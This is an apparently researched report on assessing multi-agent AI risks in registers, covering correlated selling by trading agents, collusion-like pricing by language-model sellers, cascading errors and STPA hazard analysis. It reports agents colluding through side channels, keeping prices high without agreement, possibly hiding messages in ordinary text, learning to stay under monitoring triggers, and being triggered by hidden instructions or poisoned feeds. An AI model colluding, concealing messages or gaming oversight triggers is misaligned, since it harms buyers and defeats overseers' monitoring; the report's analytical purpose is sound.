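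The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs. Two controls outside the language model removed both effects: an automatic freeze on orders that does not wait for the model to respond, and a hard limit on losses. Wang and Saxena found no description of such a freeze in 15 published designs for trading agents. The simulated agents repeated decisions from the earlier tests, however, so the result depends on whether live agents would decide the same way in a falling market.

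Kohli's model has a different weakness, because its agents follow rules that Kohli wrote and are not language models. Each agent forms a view of 20 large US shares, adjusts its client's holdings and runs an automatic risk check. Many of the checks cut a client's holdings when prices swing more widely or losses build up, and the agents' trades in turn move prices. Kohli based the price movements on real returns from 1990 to 2022. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the agents alone pushed the market down by 0.6% when they managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5%, and 2.2% when they managed 15%.

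Kohli also replayed past crises with agents holding 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points. In the slower 2008 decline, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, so the final low was slightly shallower.

The most useful result for a register is which controls reduced market-wide selling. Spreading clients evenly over ten model providers made almost no difference. Giving the agents' risk checks different settings cut selling by 52%, and spreading each sale over five days cut it by 24%. Combining both measures with a cap on the agents' trading during stress cut it by 63%. Kohli's explanation is that agents with different views mostly move money from one share to another, whereas a common risk rule makes them all reduce their holdings at the same time.

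A mix of models did help when the fault lay with one provider. In Kohli's simulation, false information that reached only one provider's agents caused a fall of about 1.1% when that provider had 80% of the market, and about 0.2% when it was one of ten equal providers.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by theory alone. If a hidden instruction or a poisoned data feed can trigger every agent on one model, adding agents on that model gives no protection. A firm or regulator has to separate the agents, run them on different models or put a hard limit on their combined orders.

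The two findings are consistent if the register entry names the shared component that causes the failure. When agents sell together in a falling market, that component may be the risk rule, in which case a plan to add a second model provider would not change the risk rating. A second provider is a real control against a compromised provider, because the shared component there is the model.

Danielsson (2024) argues more broadly, also from theory, that AI amplifies weaknesses the financial system already has, such as heavy borrowing and assets that are hard to sell in a crisis. The reasons include common data and speed, and Danielsson predicts crises that arrive faster and do more damage. An entry could cite this argument to support a high severity rating for a crash, but it gives no rate for estimating likelihood.

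### How far the evidence applies to deployed agents

The main reason for caution is that few firms seem to connect their agents. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that supply agents, and found that as of mid-2026, firms rarely designed their agents to coordinate. A firm might have many agents without having combined them into a system. Agents that dealt with customers usually worked within tight limits. One agent might pass a query to a specialist, but it handed over the whole original message, and often only one agent was active at a time. This gives agents few chances to misread one another. Coding tools were an exception, since a lead agent may start several others to work on parts of a task.

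This is good evidence for rating many entries about miscoordination and cascading failure as low likelihood today. It is weaker evidence about correlated failure, which can happen without any connection between agents. Wang and Saxena write that the US broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. Those agents could all respond to the same headline without being connected.

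Reid and colleagues also describe unplanned contact between agents. Outside agents contact customer services, and staff members' own agents may meet in shared documents, calendars and code. The consultation was small. They thank ten people for describing industry practice and call the result a snapshot of a rapidly moving market.

Simulations can also overstate or understate a risk. Experimenters choose conditions that put agents under pressure, such as scarce computing time, and they often leave out the people who would step in. Kohli acknowledges that traders who anticipate the agents' sales could soften a crash or make it worse, and that the model omits bonds and other assets whose prices may react more sharply. Nobody can yet check the model against real trades by such agents, because no data exist at a useful scale. Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations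 match real deployments. Until more of these studies exist, an entry should use an experiment mainly to show that a failure is possible and how it happens. Any estimate of the failure's likelihood needs other support, such as the register holder's own logs or a test with the holder's own agents.

The table uses three grades, which do not come from published guidance. A risk is "seen in deployment" if it has caused harm outside a test. It is "seen in experiment" if researchers observed it in working agents, or in a simulation that used decisions measured from such agents. It is "argued only" if its only support is theory, a scenario or a simulation whose agents follow assumed rules. Older automated systems and language-model agents have separate columns because a harm from one is only indirect evidence about the other. A dash means none of the evidence above covers that case.

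| Risk | Older automated systems | Language-model agents | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with one goal clash over conventions or roles | – | Seen in experiment | Driving test by Hammond and colleagues, on older models; role and instruction tests by Huang and colleagues |
| Agents with separate goals reach a poor joint result | Seen in experiment | Seen in experiment | Fund run by Anand and colleagues; computing queue by Huang and colleagues |
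| One agent's error grows or spreads as others act on it | Seen in deployment | Seen in experiment | Flash crash of 2010; rewriting test by Hammond and colleagues, on older models |
| A group adopts a wrong answer from its majority or leader | – | Seen in experiment | Group decisions studied by Huang and colleagues |
| Many agents sell at once on a shared signal or rule | Seen in deployment | Seen in experiment | Market falls of 1987 and 2007; fake-headline test by Wang and Saxena |
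| A fault at one model provider moves a whole market | – | Argued only | Simulation by Kohli; theory in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* |
| AI makes financial crises faster and more severe | – | Argued only | Theory by Danielsson |

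## Evidence on collusion-like effects in markets

In most of the experiments above, something visibly went wrong, such as a car blocking an ambulance or investors draining a fund. But when the price of the kettle rises from $40 to $50, every agent is doing its job and no log contains an error. The rise is a collusion-like effect, meaning that agents reach an outcome like a cartel's, with or without an agreement. Economists have found such effects in simulated markets and in a few real ones, but they disagree about the cause.

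### How prices stay high without an agreement

Suppose the ten kettle agents have reached $50 and one of them tries a cut.

1. It lowers its price to $47 and wins most of the next day's sales.
2. The other nine agents read the new price, see their own sales fall and cut their prices too.
3. The first agent's extra sales disappear, and every seller now earns less on each kettle.
4. One agent returns to $50 and the others follow.
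5. After several such episodes, each agent's records show that a cut brings one good day and then a run of bad ones, so the agents stop cutting.

The agents can do this without exchanging messages because each can see the others' prices, but they need to notice a price cut quickly and give weight to later profits. If rivals took a month to respond, a cut might well be profitable. A language-model agent may skip the first four steps, since its training text includes accounts of price wars.

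Economists judge how far prices have risen against two benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which no seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly price is the one that a single owner of all the sellers would choose to earn the most in total. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates both for a simulated market in which four sellers offer similar products that cost 1.00 each to supply:

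| Benchmark | Price | Profit per seller in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.33 | 0.08 |
| Monopoly | 2.05 | 0.20 |

The usual profit measure places an actual result between the two:

profit measure = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

If each seller earns 0.14, the measure is (0.14 − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08), or 0.5. A result of 0 matches competition and 1 matches monopoly.

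In the same market, a seller has an incentive to cut its price. If it drops from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others keep their prices unchanged, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34. If the others then return to the competitive price and it has to join them, it earns 0.08 a round, 0.12 less than before the cut. One such round cancels most of the 0.14 gain, and a second turns it into a loss.

In a real market nobody knows the two benchmarks exactly, so a register entry has to use a substitute, such as the price before the agents arrived, adjusted for changes in cost.

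### Learning programs and petrol stations

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the idea of algorithmic collusion to about 2015. It became widely debated in 2020, when Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated pairs of sellers that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the fund-run experiment. The programs learned only from what they had earned at past prices and could not communicate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. According to Lee, they had learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

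The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where many petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues, citing a 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues, report that stations' margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% in local markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with more than one. According to Lee, margins in the two-competitor markets rose only after both competitors had adopted the software. That is close to the sorting test, because one adaptive seller facing an ordinary rival made no difference.

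These percentages refer to margins, not pump prices. If a station earns 8 cents a litre over the wholesale price, a 28% increase in its margin adds a little over 2 cents to what a driver pays. A register entry that quotes the 28% without saying that it refers to margins would greatly overstate the severity.

Other field evidence is less direct. Lee cites Musolff (2022), who found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with collusion without an agreement. Adams and colleagues (2026) found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, although software that only predicts demand better could have the same effect.

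By the grades used for the earlier risks, collusion-like effects are "seen in deployment" among older pricing programs and "seen in experiment" among language-model agents. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI tools for pricing, but Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, consider such deployments too recent to have produced public data at scale.

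### Sellers that use language models

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which two agents running OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could read both agents' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The prompt set the highest long-run profit as the goal and did not suggest coordination or retaliation.

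Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the prompt, which differed only in wording that would not stand out in a review. The version that repeated the importance of long-run profit led to profits close to monopoly level. Pointing out that a lower price usually sells more led to lower prices, though they were still above the competitive level.

To find out why prices stayed up, Fish and colleagues restarted the simulation from earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set prices higher by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The aim of avoiding a price war was therefore one cause of the high prices, though the effect was small enough that there may be others.

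A third prompt told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory makes cutting prices more attractive. The average price hardly moved (1.685 compared with 1.689), and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes. A deployer who added this instruction as a control would have had little effect on the price.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had led to the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so the profit measure was about 0.43.

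What the agents can see matters at least as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated two sellers of an identical product, where every buyer goes to the cheaper one. When the agents chose a price every round and read the full history, including the rival's prices, buyers kept only 15% of the value that trade created. When the agents instead saw a summary of their own results and set a range of prices only every 25 or 50 rounds, buyers kept 95%.

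In a separate market with slightly different products, hiding the rival's price or summarising the history each roughly halved the price increase. Limiting the information agents receive is therefore a possible control, which a marketplace could partly apply. But in one run that mixed the two kinds of agent, an agent that could not see its rival's price still inferred from its own sales that high prices were profitable. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with 0.36 when the agent could see the rival's price and about 0.11 under competition. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the figures are examples, not estimates.

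**The choice of model** also changes the result. Lee filled the four-seller market with the cheapest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, first one model at a time, then in mixtures. Lee ran every combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and the figures below cover the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit measure | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
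| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

The GPT sellers had the lowest profit measure and the highest price. Their prices rose so far above the monopoly price that many buyers stopped buying, which hurt both sellers and buyers. A register that tracked only profits would record that market as competitive, so an entry needs to include price as well.

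The GPT sellers used GPT-5 nano. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-5.2 settled between the two benchmarks. The markets also differed, but a register entry that names only "GPT" or its developer is little help in predicting how the agent will set prices.

Mixing models among the sellers did not reliably make the market more competitive. The profit measure averaged 0.31 across all the mixtures and 0.40 when all four sellers used the same model, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the market with one of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market. Kohli's simulations of selling likewise showed little benefit from spreading clients over more providers.

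Differences between sellers had a larger effect in experiments by Keppo and colleagues with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents with long horizons raised prices 22% above the competitive level. Replacing one with an agent told to care mainly about immediate profit cut the increase to 10%, and giving one agent less data cut it to 7%. When one seller used a large version of the model and the other a small one, the increase was still 21%, because the large model led and the small one followed.

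Instructions not to collude have had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that agents using GPT-5-mini responded to an explicit warning against collusion. In *Institutional AI* (2026), simulated firms chose how much to produce rather than what to charge. A prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion there, but outside enforcement did. A seller should therefore test such a prompt against other agents before listing it as a control.

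Collusion-like effects can also appear in which products firms sell. Lee describes an earlier experiment with two language-model firms and two products, in which each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. They divided the market without exchanging a message. Monitoring that compared only the two firms' prices for the same product could miss this.

All these agents could affect one another only through the market. In an experiment published in 2026 by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated vending-machine businesses, agents could also communicate in other ways, and according to Fish and colleagues, they used those channels to collude. Messages between agents may provide evidence of an agreement, so a register entry should state whether the agents could contact one another. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents could also hide messages in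 ordinary text.

### Objections to the experiments

Critics of the older experiments point out that the simulated sellers needed unrealistically long training. Bichler and colleagues paired seven learning methods, not including Q-learning, in every combination. After 10 million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached the competitive range, which counts against the idea that pricing software generally learns to collude. But pairs that learned only from their own results typically needed about 600,000 rounds to get there, which would take more than 1,600 years at one price a day, or about 14 months at one price a minute.

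A simulation's final state may therefore be a poor guide to a market in its first year. Some of these learners also charge more than the competitive price while still learning, so slow learning can itself be harmful.

The objection is much weaker for language models, which need no training in the particular market. In most of the combinations Lee tested, the runs that settled did so within 30 rounds, which is a month if prices are set daily.

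A second objection is that the markets studied have very few sellers, and the evidence on whether this matters conflicts. Keppo and colleagues found that sellers raised prices by 36% in markets of three, 11% in markets of four and 3% in markets of five. But Lee's four Claude sellers charged about 44% more than the competitive price, and in a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four sellers kept their prices at the highest level allowed. The models and market rules differed, so nobody can yet say how many sellers a market needs for the risk to disappear.

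The kettle market has ten sellers, and none of these experiments did. They also left out much of what happens on a real marketplace, such as new sellers arriving and costs changing from week to week. An entry for the kettles could cite the experiments to explain how the price might have risen, but it would need the marketplace's price history as evidence that this happened.

The hardest objection to settle is that high prices may come from poor learning rather than strategy. Lee summarises several studies of learning programs that make this case. Some programs stop exploring before they discover that a lower price would earn more, and others reach high prices because of how their learning rule works. Neither process involves programs punishing each other for cutting prices.

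Language models seem able to price sensibly when they have no rivals. GPT-4 found a nearly ideal price within 100 rounds in all three single-seller tests that Fish and colleagues ran, which is evidence against simple incompetence. Their evidence of punishment in the two-seller market is weaker. Under the prompt that led to the highest prices, a 10-cent price cut by one seller was associated with a cut of only about 1 cent by the other in the next round.

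Lee found something similar. During the first 30 rounds, the Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their prices about half the time after a rival undercut them. Later they did so only about one time in five. Undercutting them at that stage would usually have drawn no price cut in response, so the price stayed up in large part because the agents had stopped changing their prices.

Some results were mistakes. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price settled there. The sellers in those runs earned less than half of what they would have earned under competition, yet they described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. This looks more like a correlated harm than an emergent one, because the likely cause is an opening price that all four sellers took from the same model. Hiding the sellers' prices from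 one another and checking whether they still settled at 3.00 would test this.

Keppo and colleagues reply that the high price harms consumers, whatever process produced it. They are right about severity, since a buyer who pays $50 for the kettle loses the same $10 either way, but the choice of control depends on the process. If agents hold prices up because they expect punishment, showing them less about their rivals might help. If they are stuck at an opening price, the remedy is to change that price or make them try others. An investigator can test which is happening by lowering one agent's price for a few days and recording whether the others follow.

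### What the law covers

A cartel is illegal because its members agree. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. EU and UK law also prohibits "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination that still requires some contact between firms. Sellers who independently decide to match one another's public prices are generally acting lawfully. Economists call this tacit collusion, and they call it explicit collusion when the parties communicate.

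Fish and colleagues imagine a careful merchant who asks a chatbot whether it would collude with other sellers. When they asked ChatGPT in 2024, it said it would not. Several merchants could receive that answer, use the model in good faith to set prices and still end up charging their customers more. Hammond and colleagues note that existing law may not cover some forms of collusion between AI systems.

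The law can more easily reach the arrangements around the agents. The US Department of Justice's case against RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software, targeted information sharing between competitors. Fish and colleagues also quote a law firm's warning that it is a red flag to adopt pricing software on the understanding that competitors will use it to stabilise prices. An entry should therefore record whether the sellers share a supplier or a source of private data, even if they have not spoken to each other.

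Liability would be difficult to assign even if the law changed. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise the price, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which followed a few cents below. A rule aimed at whoever raised the price would miss the sellers that gained the most. The marketplace could also be involved. *Institutional AI* cites work in which a platform and its sellers each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of buyers' shopping agents. The marketplace's possible involvement is one reason the choice of who records the risk raises conflicts of interest.

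The wording of an entry matters for the same reason. Researchers often write "algorithmic collusion" for any high price that learning programs reach without human design, and Reid and colleagues use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour without implying intent. A lawyer may read such words as an accusation, and Bichler and colleagues avoid "collusion" because of its meaning in competition law. "Prices above the competitive level, with no known agreement" is safer and more accurate.

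The legal position should have its own field in the entry, with the country and the date of the last check, because competition authorities are still working out their guidance on pricing algorithms. A separate field also helps prevent a legal finding from closing the whole entry. If a seller records the kettle price only as a compliance risk, its lawyers can close the entry after finding that there was no agreement, even if buyers are still paying $50.

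## Writing the entry and estimating the risk

An entry on an interaction risk needs several fields that an ordinary register lacks, including the legal position. Eight fields were enough for the severed cable because one company owned the cable, bore the loss and could lay the conduit. No single company is in that situation with pricing agents.

### Fields that an ordinary register lacks

Seven extra fields cover most of the difference. They are a proposal, not published guidance, although several adapt ideas from Reid and colleagues.

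The entry needs to state which agents it covers. On a marketplace, it should cover the sellers' pricing agents, older repricing programs, and the marketplace's ranking algorithm. Repricing programs belong in the set because an agent reacts to a rival's price whatever kind of software set it, and the ranking algorithm belongs because it affects which offer buyers see first. Reid and colleagues warn that even defining the boundary of this set is difficult, because agents and the links between them change during deployment. A rule such as "every program that can change the price of this product on this marketplace" therefore works better than a list of names, which is wrong as soon as another seller arrives. A dated count next to the rule shows how large the set was at the last check.

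A second field records the shared medium through which the agents affect one another, which Reid and colleagues call the substrate. It can be a network, a message format, a price list or a folder. They describe a public experiment, AI Village, in which one agent invented a list of 93 contacts and another created an empty file with the list's name in a shared file system. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days looking for it. An entry about that failure would need to name the file system, because the agents' messages alone would not explain why the belief lasted.

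The conditions under which the risk appears should be specific enough for somebody to check. For example, the marketplace can confirm that "at least two sellers' agents read rivals' prices and change their own at least once a day", whereas "agents compete" is too loose. Checkable conditions also let the entry record how often the conditions occur separately from how often failure follows when they do, as the ambulance example required.

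The entry also needs an indicator measured across the whole population of agents, such as the median price at all ten sellers or the number of firms whose agents fail on the same day. Somebody has to calculate it, and a set level should trigger a review. Reid and colleagues advise hiding such triggers from participants when crossing them sets off an automatic response, because agents could learn to stay just below the limit. The entry can therefore name the indicator and keep the trigger level in a restricted note.

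Another field records what each party can see. For example, a deployer may not know whether the other agents run on the same model as its own unless the shared rules require disclosure. Filling in this field sometimes changes the next step. If one party knows the costs and another knows the prices, neither can calculate the margin until they share data, so they need a data-sharing agreement before any monitoring.

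Each control needs its own owner and a record of its type. Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention, recovery, assurance (checking that the other controls work) and foundational controls such as logging and agent identity. The type matters for the rating because prevention lowers the likelihood and recovery lowers the severity, while assurance lowers neither and only gives better grounds for believing the estimate.

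The last field gives the evidence grade (seen in deployment, seen in experiment, or argued only) and the kind of agent and model version that the evidence concerns.

### An entry for ten sellers

The kettle's rise from $40 to $50 would probably attract attention, but a smaller rise on a cheaper product is easier to miss. Suppose ten sellers on a marketplace offer the same phone charger and together sell 10,000 a day. If the price rises from $10 to $11 while costs and sales stay the same, buyers pay an extra 10,000 × $1 × 365, or $3.65 million a year. With equal shares, each seller takes in an extra $365,000.

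The entry below is illustrative apart from the arithmetic and the evidence grade.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The price of a phone charger stays above the competitive level at all ten sellers, with no known agreement |
| Consequence | Buyers pay more; some may go without |
| Sorting test | Passes, on judgement; emergent. Nobody has yet tested the agents against fixed prices |
| Agents and boundary | Every program that can change this charger's price on the marketplace, and the ranking algorithm. Ten sellers on 1 October 2026 |
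| Shared medium | The public price list, which updates every hour |
| Conditions | At least two sellers' agents read rivals' prices and change their own daily or more often; no seller has undercut the rest for 30 days |
| Population indicator | Median price at the ten sellers, minus the rise in wholesale and shipping costs since the agents arrived; calculated weekly. Trigger level in a restricted note |
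| What each party can see | Sellers: their own costs, instructions and agent logs, and rivals' prices. Marketplace: all prices and sales, but no costs or agent logs. Model developer: use of its model, but not which customers compete. Competition authority: complaints, and whatever it formally requests |
| Severity | $2.2 million to $3.65 million a year for buyers |
| Likelihood | No single figure; see the three scenarios |
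| Evidence grade | Seen in deployment for older pricing programs; seen in experiment for language-model agents, though not with ten sellers |
| Prevention controls and owners | Show rivals' prices once a day instead of hourly (marketplace); make the agent try a lower price every week (each seller) |
| Recovery control and owner | Block automated price rises for two weeks when the indicator reaches its trigger (marketplace) |
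| Assurance control and owners | Joint test every six months (marketplace runs it; sellers take part) |
| Foundational control and owners | Declaration of each agent's model and supplier (sellers supply it; marketplace keeps it) |
| Legal position | Australia, checked 1 October 2026: no known contact between sellers |
| Holder | To be agreed |
| Status | Open; review on 1 January 2027, or sooner if a seller joins or changes its agent |

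The severity is a range because only part of the dollar may be an overcharge. If 40 cents of it covers more expensive components, buyers lose 60 cents a charger, or $2.19 million a year.

Sales may also fall. If 5% of buyers give up at $11, the other 9,500 a day overpay by $3.47 million a year, while 500 a day go without a charger. Each seller's extra revenue drops to about $164,000, less than half the earlier figure, although buyers are no better off. Using the sellers' extra revenue to measure the harm in the register would therefore greatly understate it.

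### Estimating an error that passes down a chain

For cascading failure, the entry needs an estimate for the whole chain. Suppose five agents at different firms handle a customs declaration in turn, and each makes a mistake of its own in 2% of declarations. Each later agent might catch an inherited mistake or miss it. For an error to reach the end, every agent after the one that made it must miss it, so with a miss rate m the share of wrong declarations is roughly

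2% × (1 + m + m² + m³ + m⁴)

The table shows where the wrong declarations come from.

| Agent that made the error | Later agents miss half | Later agents miss 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | 0.13% | 1.31% |
| Freight forwarder | 0.25% | 1.46% |
| Shipping line | 0.50% | 1.62% |
| Customs broker | 1.00% | 1.80% |
| Importer | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Total | 3.9% | 8.2% |

The totals count a declaration twice if it contains two errors. If each declaration is counted once, 3.8% of final outputs are wrong in one case and 7.9% in the other. In both cases, each firm would record 2% in its own register.

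The higher miss rate is plausible when the agents share blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite one study in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier agents' errors. Another study they cite found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The miss rate also determines whether the length of the chain matters. At 50%, adding more agents barely changes the share of declarations that are wrong, which levels off just below 4%. At 90%, a chain of ten agents would get about 12% wrong.

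The same sum can be used to compare controls. If the exporter halved its error rate, the total would fall by only 0.06 percentage points at the lower miss rate and by about 0.66 at the higher one. A check on the finished declaration that catches half of all errors would halve the total at either miss rate.

To measure the miss rate, the firms can insert known errors and count how many get through. Reid and colleagues (2025) suggest testing the misread chart this way, by injecting the wrong order quantity in a simulation and adding up the cost of the materials, overtime and transport that follow. Different types of error need separate tests, because agents may well catch a shipment that weighs ten times too much and still pass on a believable but wrong tariff code.

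### Estimating failures that coincide

Correlated failure needs a different calculation. Suppose 100 pharmacies in a region each use an agent to order the next day's medicines, and each agent fails on 1% of days. If a few fail on the same day, patients can go to another pharmacy, but if ten or more fail, the others run out too.

If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more agents fail on the same day comes from the binomial formula. It is the sum, for every k from 10 to 100, of

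C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k pharmacies out of 100. The result is about 0.000000076, which is below one in ten million. The region could expect such a day about once in 36,000 years.

Now suppose 50 of the agents run on the same model, and half of their failures come from that model. All 50 then fail together on 0.5% of days, or about 1.8 days a year. Each agent still fails on 1% of days, and the region still averages one pharmacy failure a day, so neither a pharmacy's own entry of 1% nor the regional average would show the difference.

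Comparing the dates on which pharmacies fail would show whether the failures are linked. Two pharmacies with independent failures would both fail on the same day about once in 27 years, while two that share the model would do so almost twice a year. Just two pharmacies could notice this by swapping records, but they would need the model developer's help to confirm the cause.

A year without a joint failure is weak evidence that the risk is absent. If joint failures occur on 0.5% of days, there is still a 16% chance of a year without one. Three such years in a row would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of that is only about 0.4%.

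The weakest input is the assumption that half the failures have a common cause. If only a tenth did, all 50 pharmacies would fail together about once every 2.7 years, which is still some 13,000 times as often as the independent calculation predicts for ten or more failing together. Including a common cause in the estimate therefore matters much more than getting its exact share right.

### When to use a range or scenarios

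Both calculations estimate the group's risk from figures for separate agents. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to hazard analysis for engineers, lists four conditions under which this works. The parts must operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, be free of feedback loops, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine in pairs and then combine. The customs chain comes close enough to meeting these conditions once the calculation includes the miss rate, because errors travel in only one direction. The pharmacies meet them once the common cause has its own term. The charger market does not, because each agent's price depends on the others' prices and affects them in turn.

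Leveson and Thomas also warn about very small probability estimates. The maker of a lithium-ion aircraft battery determined that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The malfunction also cut power to the system that should have cleared the smoke. Whoever writes the pharmacies' entry could repeat that mistake by listing a backup agent as a control without checking which model it uses.

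A single figure makes sense when the holder has counted failures of the same agents under the same conditions. If the calculation is sound but an input is uncertain, the entry should give a range, such as 4% to 8% for the customs chain, and name the input to measure to narrow it. If the ends of the range fall in different boxes of the rating grid, the higher rating is safer until somebody measures that input.

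An estimate from a simulation should usually be a range too. Reid and colleagues (2025) recommend multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation predicts the real system less well. For example, three failures in 200 runs is a rate of 1.5%, and a safety factor of three raises it to 4.5%. The entry should show both numbers and explain the choice of factor, because another analyst might reasonably choose five.

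The method doesn't help if the simulation produced no failures, because any factor times zero is zero. By a standard statistical rule, 300 runs without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend disrupting the system to look for rare failures instead of repeating normal conditions.

Public records rarely fill the gap. Databases such as the AI Incident Database mostly contain failures that became public, and Reid and colleagues point out that firms have reputational reasons not to disclose subtler ones. Dividing known incidents by deployments would therefore probably give a rate that is much too low.

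When feedback could change the outcome itself, scenarios are more informative than a range. Darius and colleagues use them to identify risks in settings where nobody has measured frequencies. The charger entry could have three:

- One seller undercuts the rest within a month, and the price returns to $10. Buyers lose about $300,000.
- The price stays at $11 for a year because every cut meets an immediate response. Buyers lose $3.65 million.
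- The price reaches $12 and stays there for a year. Buyers lose up to $7.3 million, if sales hold.

Each scenario needs an early sign that the marketplace can watch for, such as a price cut that rivals do not match, three months with no cuts, or a second round of increases. If the register requires a likelihood, the holder can choose one for each scenario and mark it as a judgement.

### Finding causes with hazard analysis

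To fill in most of these fields, somebody has to work out how the harm could happen. One way is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas explain in their handbook. It assumes that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work as designed.

One of their examples took place on car ferries in the US state of Washington. A rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. On a ferry, every parked car moves with its engine off. The devices disabled the rental cars, and the ferries could not unload until tow trucks arrived.

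*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA to AI systems, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used it for advanced AI models. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out the method in four steps, which the charger market can illustrate.

1. **Define the purpose.** The analyst names the losses to avoid and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in bad conditions. Here the loss is money that buyers overpay, and the hazard is a price that stays above its cost-adjusted level while nobody undercuts it.
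2. **Model the control structure.** This is a diagram of who can give commands to whom and what feedback they receive. An agent sets its own price and reads its sales and its rivals' prices. The seller's staff set the agent's limits and see its profits. The marketplace makes rules for every seller and sees every price, but sets none.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** A command can be unsafe because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
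4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why a controller would act that way. The marketplace's dashboard might compare each seller with the market average, for example, so that when all ten raise their prices together, none stands out.

The third step fills in several fields of the entry.

| Control action | When it is unsafe | Field it helps to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Agent raises its price | The only reason is that a rival raised its price | Conditions |
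| Agent lowers its price | Costs fall and it does not lower the price | Population indicator |
| Agent matches a rival's cut | It responds within the hour, before the cut has won any buyers | Shared medium, and how often it updates |
| Marketplace blocks automated price rises | It acts only after several months | Recovery control and its owner |

Thomas then turns each unsafe action into a requirement in a fixed form, such as "the controller must give a command within a certain time of an event". For the charger, the requirement is that the marketplace must block automated price rises within 24 hours of the indicator reaching its trigger. This gives the entry a control, an owner and a deadline.

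*From Silos to Systems* found that the third step needed little change for AI systems. But whether an action counted as too early or too late often depended on the people and organisations involved, so the analyst needs to understand both the market and the software.

Matching a rival's price cut does harm only when all the sellers do it quickly, so the analysis must also cover combinations of actions. In the doctoral thesis *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin extends STPA to unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers, and looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in their authority. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the extended method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*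 (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) uses another extension of STPA to study coordination in drone swarms.

These teams were trying to work together, whereas sellers are rivals, so applying the method to a marketplace goes beyond the evidence. Searching for gaps still seems useful. In the charger market, nobody is responsible for comparing prices with costs, because the sellers have the costs and the marketplace has every seller's prices.

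Hazard analysis also helps to separate controls that rule out a failure from those that only make it less likely. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) favours rules that software enforces on the flow of data between an agent's tools, because such rules could guarantee that an unsafe flow never happens. In an entry, an enforced rule can eliminate one cause of a failure. A second language model that reviews the first one's work may still miss failures, so somebody has to estimate how often it does.

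STPA does not estimate how likely a risk is. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, it found every cause that older methods found and many more, but they are promoting the method, and a longer list of causes does not show which are common.

### Getting figures from joint tests

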